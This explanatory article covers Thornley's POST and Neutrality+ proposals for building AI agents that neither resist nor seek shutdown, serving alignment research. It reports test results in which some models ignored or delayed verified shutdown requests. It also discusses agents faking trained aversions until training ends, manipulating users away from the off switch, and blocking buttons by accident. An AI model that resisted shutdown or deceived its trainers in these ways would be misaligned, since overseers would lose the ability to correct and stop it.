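# Neutrality+: Elliott Thornley's principle for agents that do not resist shutdown

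## The shutdown problem and preferences only between same-length trajectories

Neutrality+ is a decision rule under which an artificial agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how its choices change the probability of shutdown at each moment. The philosopher Elliott Thornley presents the rule in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, last revised July 2026), as part of a proposal for building agents that do useful work and still let people switch them off. He derives it from POST, a simpler condition on the agent's preferences.

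The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the third requirement, a useless object would qualify. Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* that if only useless agents can be shut down, some developer will build useful agents that can't be. The first two requirements are hard to meet because nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Some philosophers, including David Thorstad, doubt that the problem is this hard.

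Current models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and had seven models carry on from there. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for 63,000 tests in all. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with a coding agent). The highest failure rate for any model on any collection was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

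When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's figure rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of that is reasonable suspicion. The researchers also planted fake shutdown orders in files that the agents read during their tasks, and Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. But suspicion can't explain everything, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then delayed stopping because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. These tests measure the first demand but provide little evidence about the second, because no model had the chance to disable an off switch.

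### Why complete preferences cause trouble

In Thornley's argument, a trajectory is a possible "life" of an agent, the sequence of states and actions up to its shutdown. Its length is the number of timesteps before the agent receives the shutdown signal. For example, an agent that earns $6 at the first timestep and $2 at the second, then receives the signal, has a trajectory of length 2. Trajectories in which the signal never comes share a length of their own.

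A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. Its expected utility is the average of the trajectories' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of utility 8 or 4 has an expected utility of 6. Two lotteries are same-length if they give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one that gives those lengths probabilities of 90% and 10%. Neither is same-length with a lottery that makes length 1 certain.

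"Preference" is defined by behaviour throughout. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The definition does not depend on what the agent feels or judges, which suits engineers because they can observe and reward choices.

Nate Soares and coauthors gave the first theorem on the shutdown problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and Thornley added more in 2024. The theorems show that an ordinary goal-directed agent will be neutral about its shutdown button only under exact conditions that a small change can upset. For example, an agent that maximizes expected utility assigns one number to the prospect of an early shutdown and another to the prospect of a late one. If the two numbers differ at all, the agent has a reason to make one of them more likely. A designer could try to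 set the numbers equal, but they become unequal again when the agent finds a customer willing to pay a cent more next week.

The problem comes from completeness, the assumption that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Improving either option turns this indifference into a preference. For example, someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will prefer whichever envelope gets another dollar.

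Thornley gives a short proof of this problem. Suppose a money-making agent prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to an equally long one that earns $1. If the agent lacks a preference between the $1 trajectory and some short trajectory, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the $2 trajectory and the short one, it must prefer the short one to the $1 trajectory. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most one of the two comparisons. With a hundred equally long trajectories, each earning a dollar more than the last, the agent has a preference in at least 99 of the hundred comparisons with the short one.

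An agent that prefers some long trajectories to some short ones has an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. The reverse preference is less dangerous but still bad, because the agent could misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off.

Completeness is the premise to give up, because doing so removes the agent's incentives to interfere with the shutdown button. The agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length have to stay, because without them it would pick its actions at random. Trainers could instead leave the bad incentives in place and try to train in a strong aversion to touching the button. Thornley thinks this is worth trying but not relying on. Trainers may fail to notice subtle tampering and so reward it, the agent may learn to avoid only the particular methods they punished, and an agent that understands its situation may fake the aversion until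 training ends.

### What POST asks for

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. It has two clauses:

1. When two trajectories have the same length, the agent often prefers one to the other.
2. When two trajectories differ in length, the agent never has a preference between them.

The first clause allows the agent to be useful, and the second removes its preferences about when it is shut down. Developers can train for both with a reward scheme called DReST, which gives an agent less reward for repeating a trajectory-length.

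The two clauses fit together only if the agent's preferences have gaps. A gap is a lack of preference that remains after some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Thornley illustrates it with ice cream. Suppose you have no preference between pistachio and mint, but you prefer mint-choc-chip to mint. If you were indifferent between pistachio and mint, you would have to prefer mint-choc-chip to pistachio, since it is better than something just as good as pistachio. But you may well have no preference between those two either, in which case your lack of preference between pistachio and mint is a gap. The gap doesn't have to come from ignorance, since you might know exactly how all three taste.

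Human preferential gaps are limited in size, though. In Thornley's other example, someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown would not be swayed by an extra dollar of salary but would be by an extra billion. POST requires gaps that no improvement, however large, can close, so a POST-agent would choose at random between a short trajectory that earns a dollar and a long one that earns a fortune. Thornley concedes this difference but is not worried by it, because he sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size. His reply is reasonable, but the human examples then show only that gaps are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether a capable machine can have gaps this wide.

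### Money pumps

The traditional case against gaps is that they let others exploit you. In the ice cream shop it goes like this:

1. You hold a mint-choc-chip. The seller offers to swap it for a pistachio. You have no preference between them, so you might accept.
2. The seller then offers to swap the pistachio for a plain mint. You have no preference there either, so you might accept again.
3. You now hold a mint, having started with something you prefer to it, and you knew from the start which offers were coming.

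Decision theorists call this a money pump. The argument has some force under Thornley's behavioural definition, because an agent that lacks a preference will take each swap some of the time. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it ends up with the mint one time in four. For a POST-agent, the same trades would lead from a long trajectory earning $2, through a short one, to a long one earning $1.

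Thornley replies that the agent can choose resolutely, which means making a plan and keeping to it. Thornley's earlier essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, you can either keep the mint-choc-chip or swap it for the pistachio and keep that, and neither choice goes against any of your preferences.

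The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming, and it can foresee its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C, where B is worse than A. The policy requires it to choose C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A, because it would have foreseen that both later options were worse.

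The same essay more broadly disputes the common belief in AI safety that "coherence theorems" show that any agent must maximize expected utility or else throw away things it values. The theorems people cite do not show this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness, and does not mention exploitation. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies (roughly, ones that some alternative beats in one respect and matches in the rest), but it assumes completeness.

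In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. The simple pump above shows only that an agent might lose out, so Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. It says that an agent should not move to a later choice that could leave it worse off and cannot leave it better off, even if the agent will make that choice itself. This is a strong principle, because it forbids you to accept the pistachio even when you know that you will keep it, and it is hard to see what is wrong with accepting it then.

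Gustafsson also devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The standard, intuitive complaint is that once the mint-choc-chip is gone, the fact that you once had it shouldn't affect how you choose between pistachio and mint. This may be right as a point about rationality. But people often conflate the claim that rational agents must have complete preferences with the claim that advanced artificial agents will have them. Thornley separates the two, and shutdownability depends on the second. If a developer can train an agent to keep to its plans, the agent will do so whether or not doing so is rational.

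### A dominance argument

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, attack incompleteness without any trading. Their subject is value: whether two outcomes can be such that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are like this, and that a slightly better artist's life still does not beat the banker's. One coin toss decides the lives of two people:

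| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first an artist, second a banker | first a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | both slightly better-off artists | both bankers |

Lottery 2 looks better because both lotteries give each person an even chance of being a banker or an artist, but the artist is better off in Lottery 2. Yet no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues find it very plausible that a lottery can be better only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other, a principle they call Negative Dominance. They also find it very plausible that what is better for each person is better overall. These two principles conflict if the lives are incomparable, which they count against incomparability. They allow that a defender of incomparability could reject Negative Dominance, and they think this is the most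 natural response.

The puzzle is less of a problem for POST than one might expect. It needs two people whose lives can be swapped, whereas a POST-agent's preferential gaps are between different lengths of its own trajectory. A POST-agent also doesn't have to violate Negative Dominance. Suppose it ranks lotteries by their expected utility at each length. If it prefers one lottery to another, the first must have higher expected utility at some length, so some trajectory in the first must be better than an equally long trajectory in the second, as Negative Dominance requires.

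### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

A more troubling objection for Thornley's purposes is about what agents with gaps would turn into. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) raise it in *Why Not Subagents?*, which they wrote partly in response to an early version of the proposal. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both like the new topping better. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, while David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. As a pair they have gaps, because John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

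They can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up the first veto with some probability, and David gives up the second with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom, which they both like less. The contract also fills in the pair's missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this result to any agent that prefers B to A and has no preference between either of them and C. Such an agent can gain by completing its preferences in this randomized way.

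POST-agents fit the pattern exactly, with a long trajectory earning $1 in place of the mushroom, a long one earning $2 in place of the pepperoni, and a short one in place of the anchovy. An agent that signed such a contract could end up with preferences about when it shuts down, which POST was supposed to rule out. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that either incomplete preferences are no use for shutdownability or someone has to find a way around the argument.

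Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they do not offer a rigorous proof, that both friends must expect the same offers, and that the friends ignore the future when trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. "No preference" also means different things in the two accounts. Wentworth and Lorell's pair gets stuck because it refuses to trade when it has no preference. Thornley's agent would choose at random, so it would sometimes go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and its policy would stop it from going back.

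Sami Petersen (2023) responded with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which states that Wentworth and Lorell's claim about dominated strategies is false. An agent with gaps in its preferences can choose at the outset a plan that no other available plan beats, and then carry it out. The results hold for decision problems of any size.

Thornley's policy protects the agent from exploitation, but it may also make the agent behave as if it had no preferential gaps. Suppose a POST-agent following the policy has turned down a short trajectory worth $5. It can no longer accept a short one worth $3, so if it is offered that or a long one worth $1, it will always take the long one. To an observer, it will seem to prefer later shutdown. After enough refusals of this kind, its behavior would be indistinguishable from that of an agent with complete preferences, although that might take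 a very long time or never happen. Planning everything at the start does not obviously help. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only "frontloads" the narrowing, so that it all happens at timestep zero.

Thornley concedes part of this point. Agents with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by sticking to a policy, but they can avoid them just as well by completing their preferences, and how to ensure that they stick to a policy instead is an open question. Money pumps don't settle which method an agent will use, since both work. That depends on which habit training instils and whether the agent keeps it once it can modify itself.

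## Why such an agent would not pay to change when it is shut down

POST covers choices between trajectories whose lengths are certain. Outside training, an agent can't be certain when it will shut down, so it chooses between lotteries. Thornley therefore needs an argument that leads from random choice between known lengths to a refusal to spend anything on changing the odds of shutdown. It runs as follows:

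1. An agent with POST has preferences only between same-length lotteries (POSL).
2. A competent agent's choices are always between same-length lotteries.
3. An agent with no preference between some outcomes will not pay to make one of them likelier (ILPACS).
4. So the agent never pays to shift probability between trajectory-lengths (Neutrality). Since resisting shutdown almost always costs something, the agent doesn't resist.

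Developers have to train agents to satisfy POST, and they can use the same method to train POSL directly. Thornley expects competent agents to meet the other conditions on preferences and beliefs by default, because an agent that violated them would pursue its goals badly. The claim that resisting shutdown uses some resources is about the agent's circumstances rather than its preferences or beliefs.

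### From trajectories to lotteries

POSL stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries. To derive it, Thornley has to show that a POST-agent lacks a preference between lotteries that have no lengths in common and between lotteries that have only some lengths in common.

Under Negative Dominance, the principle that Tarsney and colleagues used against incomparable values, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some trajectory of the first to some trajectory of the second. When the lotteries have no lengths in common, every such pair of trajectories differs in length, so POST rules out a preference within any pair. The agent therefore has no preference between the lotteries.

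Partial overlap is harder, because a preference can look reasonable there. Suppose lottery A gives a money-making agent $3 and a trajectory of length 1 for certain. Lottery B gives it a two-in-three chance of $2 with length 1 and a one-in-three chance of $5 with length 2. Two times in three, A gives the agent something it prefers to B's result. The rest of the time, it has no preference between the results. This seems like a reason to prefer A.

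Thornley argues that if the agent generally preferred options like A, its preferences would form a loop. The proof uses two more conditions. Acyclicity requires that an agent's preferences never form a loop. Non-Arbitrariness requires that if an agent has a preference between any two partly overlapping lotteries, it also has preferences in the clearest cases. Specifically, there must be some probability short of certainty such that the agent prefers one option to another whenever the first gives a trajectory it prefers with at least that probability and never gives one it likes less.

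Suppose that two-thirds is enough. The table shows what six options yield in three equally likely states of the world:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
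| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

A is a dollar better than B in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. It therefore prefers A to B. B is a dollar better than C in states 1 and 3, and their lengths differ in state 2. Each later option in the table is also a dollar better than the next in two states and different in length in the third. F, the last option, is a dollar better than A in states 1 and 2. So the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, which violates Acyclicity. This means the agent can't have a preference between any partly overlapping lotteries.

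Requiring a higher probability of a better trajectory doesn't prevent a cycle, because the cycle can be longer. If the agent requires a 99% probability, a hundred equally likely states and two hundred options are enough to create one. An agent that satisfies POSL avoids the cycle and keeps two of the six preferences. It can prefer B to C and E to F, since both options in each pair can have either length.

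Non-Arbitrariness is the least secure premise. A trained neural network could have a few preferences between partly overlapping lotteries that follow no general rule, and then no cycle would arise. But the argument doesn't depend on this proof alone, since developers can also train agents to choose at random between such lotteries.

### Why every choice is between same-length lotteries

A POST-agent chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, so it would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown if it were certain that the two options led to different lengths. Thornley argues that competent agents are never certain of this. Suppose that resisting gives a 1% chance of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 99% chance at timestep 2, while allowing shutdown reverses those figures. Both lengths are possible either way, so the two options are same-length lotteries. Under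 POSL, the agent can therefore prefer one to the other.

The claim that all choices are like this depends on how an agent learns from evidence. If it updates its probabilities in the standard way, by conditioning on what it observes, a probability of zero stays at zero. So if an agent gives some trajectory length zero probability conditional on a certain action, and then takes that action, no later evidence could convince it that its trajectory will have that length. Such an agent would not be competent. In Thornley's example, even God's voice announcing the length would not change its mind, and it might then bet a farm against that length for nothing in return.

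One commenter on the proposal asked whether this makes POST trivial. If competent agents only choose between same-length lotteries, their choices would never directly test a preference between different lengths, and any competent agent could count as satisfying POST. Thornley answered that the claim is about an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. An agent can believe that every length is possible whatever it does and still prefer some trajectory of length 2 to some trajectory of length 1. That preference can change the agent's behavior by leading it to give something up for a better chance of length 2.

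The claim about beliefs is demanding, though, and the argument depends on it. Suppose that an agent finds a nearly certain way to disable its off switch and rounds the remaining one-in-a-million chance of early shutdown down to zero. The agent now believes that resisting and allowing shutdown share only some of their possible lengths. POSL implies that it has no preference between them, so it will sometimes resist.

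### Paying to tilt the wheel

ILPACS is short for If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley illustrates it with another ice cream shop example. The shop is giving away ice cream, and a wheel with five flavours on it determines which one you get. You have no preference between any two of them. For a dollar, the seller offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice, although he can't reduce any flavour's chance to zero. You would refuse. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when a particular flavour came up, or if, instead of paying, you had to accept a blander version of one of the flavours.

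The exact condition compares two lotteries, X and Y. X gives the outcomes X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and Y gives Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. All of these probabilities lie strictly between zero and one, and the outcomes can themselves be lotteries. Suppose that:

- the agent has no preference between any two of X's outcomes;
- for every i, it either prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ or is indifferent between them;
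- for at least one i, it prefers Xᵢ to Yᵢ.

Then it prefers X to Y. The shift is the move from the p's to the q's, and making it means accepting the worse outcomes in Y.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. Suppose that on Mondays you can either pick a flavour or spin the wheel, while on Tuesdays you have to spin but can bribe the seller. It would be strange to spin happily on Monday and pay a bribe on Tuesday. If you prefer one flavour, you should have picked it on Monday, and if you don't, you have no reason to pay the bribe.

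The other reason is that training discourages such payments. An agent that fetches coffee may choose at random between two identical cups, and its trainers have no reason to stop it. But if a barista hands over either cup with equal probability and the agent bribes the barista to favour the right-hand one, it wastes the user's money, so its trainers will give it less reward. More generally, when a trained agent chooses at random between two outcomes, the user probably doesn't mind which one it gets and wouldn't want it to spend anything to make one more likely.

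These examples work best when the lack of preference is indifference. If all five flavours are worth the same to you, you gain nothing by tilting the wheel, and paying the bribe leaves you worse off. But a POST-agent has preferential gaps between lengths, and this calculation doesn't apply to gaps. Thornley says you would refuse the bribe in either case, but an agent with gaps could have a reason to pay.

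Decision theorists often model gaps as disagreements within a committee that prefers one option to another only when its members agree. Suppose there are two possible trajectory-lengths and two committee members. One member cares above all about making the longer trajectory likelier, and the other about making the shorter one likelier. Both use money only to break ties. This committee satisfies POST, because its members agree about money when the lengths are the same and disagree whenever they differ. It also satisfies POSL. But if someone offers it better odds of the longer trajectory for a dollar, one member wants to accept and the other wants to refuse. The committee therefore has no preference, so on the behavioural definition it will pay some of the time.

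POST and POSL are therefore not enough to stop an agent from resisting shutdown, so ILPACS is essential. The Monday and Tuesday argument has less force against the committee, which would spin on Monday and sometimes bribe on Tuesday because its members can't agree. The training argument is also weaker for shutdown than for coffee. The coffee agent chooses at random because its user doesn't care which cup arrives, whereas a POST-agent chooses at random between lengths because DReST rewards it for this, even though its user may care a lot about how long it keeps working. To learn not to pay to influence shutdown, the POST-agent would have to carry over the habit of not paying from cases like the coffee cups, or its trainers would have to penalize such payments directly.

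Early evidence suggests that agents trained to choose at random between lengths become less willing to pay for one of them. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained four language models with DReST and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. In a follow-up test where the models had little to gain from influencing shutdown, it was 17 to 27 points lower. ILPACS is stricter, since under it agents would never pay, however much they stood to gain.

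### Neutrality

Neutrality follows from POSL and ILPACS. Suppose two lotteries, X and Y, give positive probability to the same trajectory-lengths. Suppose also that the agent prefers X to Y given at least one of those lengths, and either prefers X or is indifferent given each of the others. Under Neutrality, the agent will always choose X, no matter how X and Y distribute probability among the lengths.

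The proof divides each lottery into parts, one for each length. The parts of X all differ in length, so by POSL the agent has no preference between any two of them. Both lotteries give some probability to each of these lengths, so if there are at least two lengths, each part has a probability strictly between zero and one. For every length, X's part is at least as good as Y's, and for at least one length it is better. These are the conditions of ILPACS, so the agent prefers X. If there is only one length, the result is immediate.

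In earlier work, Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance. Sami Petersen has derived Neutrality without ILPACS, from the principle that an agent should prefer X to Y if X is at least as good as Y within every group of comparable trajectories and better within one of them. For a POST-agent, the trajectories of each length form such a group. But the two-member committee would violate this principle too, so his derivation doesn't remove the doubt about gaps.

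Thornley shows what Neutrality does with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent realizes that people want to shut it down, and it can either allow this or resist. Resisting costs it the one paperclip it would otherwise make at the first timestep, but makes it much more likely to survive to the second, when it would make two more:

| | Paperclips if length 1 | Paperclips if length 2 |
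|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips will resist:

- Allow: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2
- Resist: (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8

A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. If its trajectory has length 1, allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip and resisting gives it none. If its trajectory has length 2, allowing shutdown gives it three paperclips and resisting gives it two. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent always allows it. Resisting only makes the longer trajectory more likely, and a neutral agent will not give up a paperclip for that. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

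### When resisting shutdown costs something

To extend this result beyond the example, Thornley needs resistance to have the same structure elsewhere. He calls the condition Resisting Shutdown is Costly, or ReSIC. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, the agent also has some way of allowing it that meets three requirements:

- the two options are same-length lotteries;
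- allowing shutdown is at least as good for the agent given each length;
- allowing shutdown is better given at least one length.

He also needs a rule for choices among more than two options, because the behavioural definition of preference covers only pairs. An agent might choose A over R when offered just those two but pick R when a third option is present. Maximality excludes this by requiring that an agent never choose an option if it prefers another available one, and that it choose at random among the options that remain.

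Wherever ReSIC holds, for each way of resisting shutdown there is an available way of allowing it that a neutral agent prefers. By Maximality, the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, so it never resists shutdown in these cases.

Thornley thinks that ReSIC is almost always true. Resisting shutdown takes at least a little time, energy or computing power, and an agent can nearly always use those resources to pursue its goals directly. Even a tiny amount is enough to deter a neutral agent from resisting, because it gives no weight to the longer life it would gain. Seeking shutdown also takes resources, so by the same reasoning a neutral agent will almost never try to get itself switched off.

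An agent that valued resistance for its own sake would be an exception, so developers have to avoid training agents to have that preference. They can also make resistance less attractive. Even a weak and inconsistent aversion to resisting would help, though it would be too unreliable to protect anyone by itself. A believable promise to stop trading with any agent caught resisting would also help.

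The hardest cases arise when resisting shutdown doesn't set the agent back at all in pursuing its goal. A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal imagined a highly persuasive model that can finish a sentence in two ways that serve its goal equally well, one of which also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. ReSIC fails here, and Neutrality gives the model no reason to avoid or favour the manipulative sentence. The model therefore has no incentive to look for such chances. Thornley replied that people can plausibly arrange things so that preventing shutdown always sets the agent back at least a little. This is more plausible for blocking a switch than for choosing between two sentences.

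ReSIC can also fail when surviving longer would be evidence that the agent is powerful.

### Resistance by accident

An agent can also prevent its shutdown without trying to. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down. The agent puts all its resources into making paperclips and none into protecting itself, so no other option would give it more paperclips at some trajectory length and at least as many at every other length. If building the factory counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false and Neutrality doesn't stop the agent.

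Thornley regards this as accidental resistance. The agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else, and it has no reason to look for other buttons to cover. He proposes installing several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

The remedy depends on the shutdown mechanisms being independent in practice. Five buttons offer little protection if they are all in a field that the agent wants for its factory, or if they all depend on a power line it wants to divert. Engineers would have to place the mechanisms where the agent's ordinary work is unlikely to interfere with more than one of them. This is easier to do when the agent has a narrow job than when its goal gives it a use for almost everything within reach.

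## Neutrality+: definition, proof and training

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other at every trajectory-length and better at some length. Useful work often isn't like that. It can mean giving something up now for a larger return later, and the agent might shut down before the return arrives. Thornley illustrates this with a case called Exploit or Invest. An agent wants its user to have more money. Exploit earns the user $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, while Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Whichever the agent chooses, there is a 1% chance that it shuts down before the second timestep:

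| | Dollars if length 1 (probability 0.01) | Dollars if length 2 (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 |

Exploit is better at length 1 and Invest is better at length 2, so Neutrality doesn't apply. A neutral agent could always choose Invest, always choose Exploit, or toss a coin. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up each option's value across the two lengths. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3 and Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent always chooses Invest.

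### The exact rule

Let X and Y be two lotteries. Xᵢ is what X yields given that the trajectory has length i, and uᵢ(Xᵢ) is the expected utility of that, on a scale for trajectories of length i. Under Neutrality+, the agent always chooses X over Y if:

- X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths;
- Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ), where each sum runs over all the lengths in that set.

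The agent ignores only the probabilities of the lengths themselves, and still takes account of chance within each length. If Invest had an even chance of earning $6 or nothing at length 2, the agent would value it at the average, $3, for that length.

The set has to be finite because a sum over infinitely many lengths may not have a definite value. For infinite sets, Thornley proposes choosing the scales carefully, which could mean making very long trajectories count for less and less. The infinite case is plausible, since an agent with no fixed limit on how long it can run may give every length some probability.

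### A common scale

Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any one length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function can represent them. POST allows this because it requires preference gaps only between lengths. A utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Moving a zero point doesn't affect the comparison here, because it adds the same amount to both sums, but changing a unit can. For example, if a dollar counted ten times as much at length 1 as at length 2, Exploit would beat Invest by 11 to 3.

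Thornley sets the units by means of the agent's own choices, with a condition he calls the Ramsey Yardstick after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take two lotteries that each give an even chance of length 1 or length 2:

| | Dollars if length 1 (probability 0.5) | Dollars if length 2 (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 1 |

They differ only in the length at which the user gets the dollar. If the agent is indifferent between them, a dollar makes the same difference to utility at both lengths. In general, for any lotteries Xₗ and Yₗ of length l, and Xₘ and Yₘ of length m,

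uₗ(Xₗ) − uₗ(Yₗ) = uₘ(Xₘ) − uₘ(Yₘ)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between ½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ.

Developers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent in this way. The agent must learn to choose randomly between Early and Late, but to choose Early every time if its prize rises to $2. Any other improvement or worsening must likewise make it always choose the option that is now better. Random choice alone isn't enough because it could come from a preferential gap. Thornley proves that, if the agent meets the conditions in the proof below, one indifferent pair fixes the scale between two lengths and any other indifferent pair would give the same scale.

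POST doesn't guarantee any of this. An agent could satisfy both POST and Neutrality and still have a gap between Early and Late, which would leave its lengths without a common scale. So developers have to instil something more exact than random choice between lengths. An agent that can run for thousands of timesteps has thousands of lengths to place on the scale, and it would probably have to generalize from the few covered in training.

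### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

The proof uses two more conditions. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. The other condition, Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries (IBIL), concerns two lotteries, X and Y, that give each length the same probability. The agent must be indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent between a gamble on X or Z and a gamble on Y or Z with the same odds. Thornley expects competent agents to meet both conditions. IBIL is much weaker than the Independence axiom, which neutral agents sometimes violate.

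Exploit or Invest shows how the proof works. We can write each lottery as a pair of utilities, the first at length 1 and the second at length 2. Invest is X = (0, 3), and Exploit is Y = (1, 1).

1. Take a lottery slightly worse than Invest, A = (0, 2.5), with an even chance of each length. X equals A at length 1 and beats it at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to A.
2. Move one unit of utility from length 2 to length 1. The result is A* = (1, 1.5), again with an even chance of each length. The gain at one length equals the loss at the other, so by the Ramsey Yardstick the agent is indifferent between A and A*.
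3. A* equals Y at length 1 and beats it at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A* to Y.
4. The agent prefers X to A, is indifferent between A and A*, and prefers A* to Y. By Transitivity, it prefers X to Y.

The probabilities of the lengths don't matter in steps 1 and 3, because Neutrality applies however the lotteries distribute probability among the lengths. It therefore applies even though X and Y make length 2 almost certain, while A and A* make it no more likely than length 1.

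When there are more than two lengths, each transfer of utility still involves only two of them. IBIL keeps the agent indifferent when both lotteries also include the other lengths, unchanged. If X has the larger total, a series of small transfers leads to a lottery that is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one.

### Ignoring the odds without a false belief

An ordinary expected utility maximizer compares Σ p(i | X) uᵢ(Xᵢ) with Σ p(i | Y) uᵢ(Yᵢ), where p(i | X) is the probability of length i given X. Neutrality+ leaves out these probabilities. The paperclip agent expected 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting. Without the probabilities, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

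Thornley says such an agent acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect the probability of shutdown at each moment. He asks you to imagine being certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment. If that chance was small, you would still make long-term investments, but you wouldn't bother trying to stay alive.

The agent only acts as if this were true. It can know exactly how much a locked door would reduce its chance of shutdown, because that number doesn't affect its choice. This is an advantage over an older idea that Thornley rejects, which is to make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. That belief could be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover that it is false. If the agent kept the belief, it might revise its other beliefs to fit, for example by inventing new laws of physics under which nobody could switch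 it off.

But an agent that ignores its influence on the odds of early shutdown also ignores the odds themselves. Suppose that in Exploit or Invest there is a 99% chance of early shutdown, whatever the agent does. An expected utility maximizer would choose Exploit, because it is still worth $1 and Invest is now worth only 3 cents. With equal scales, an agent that follows Neutrality+ still chooses Invest, because the totals are still 3 for Invest and 2 for Exploit.

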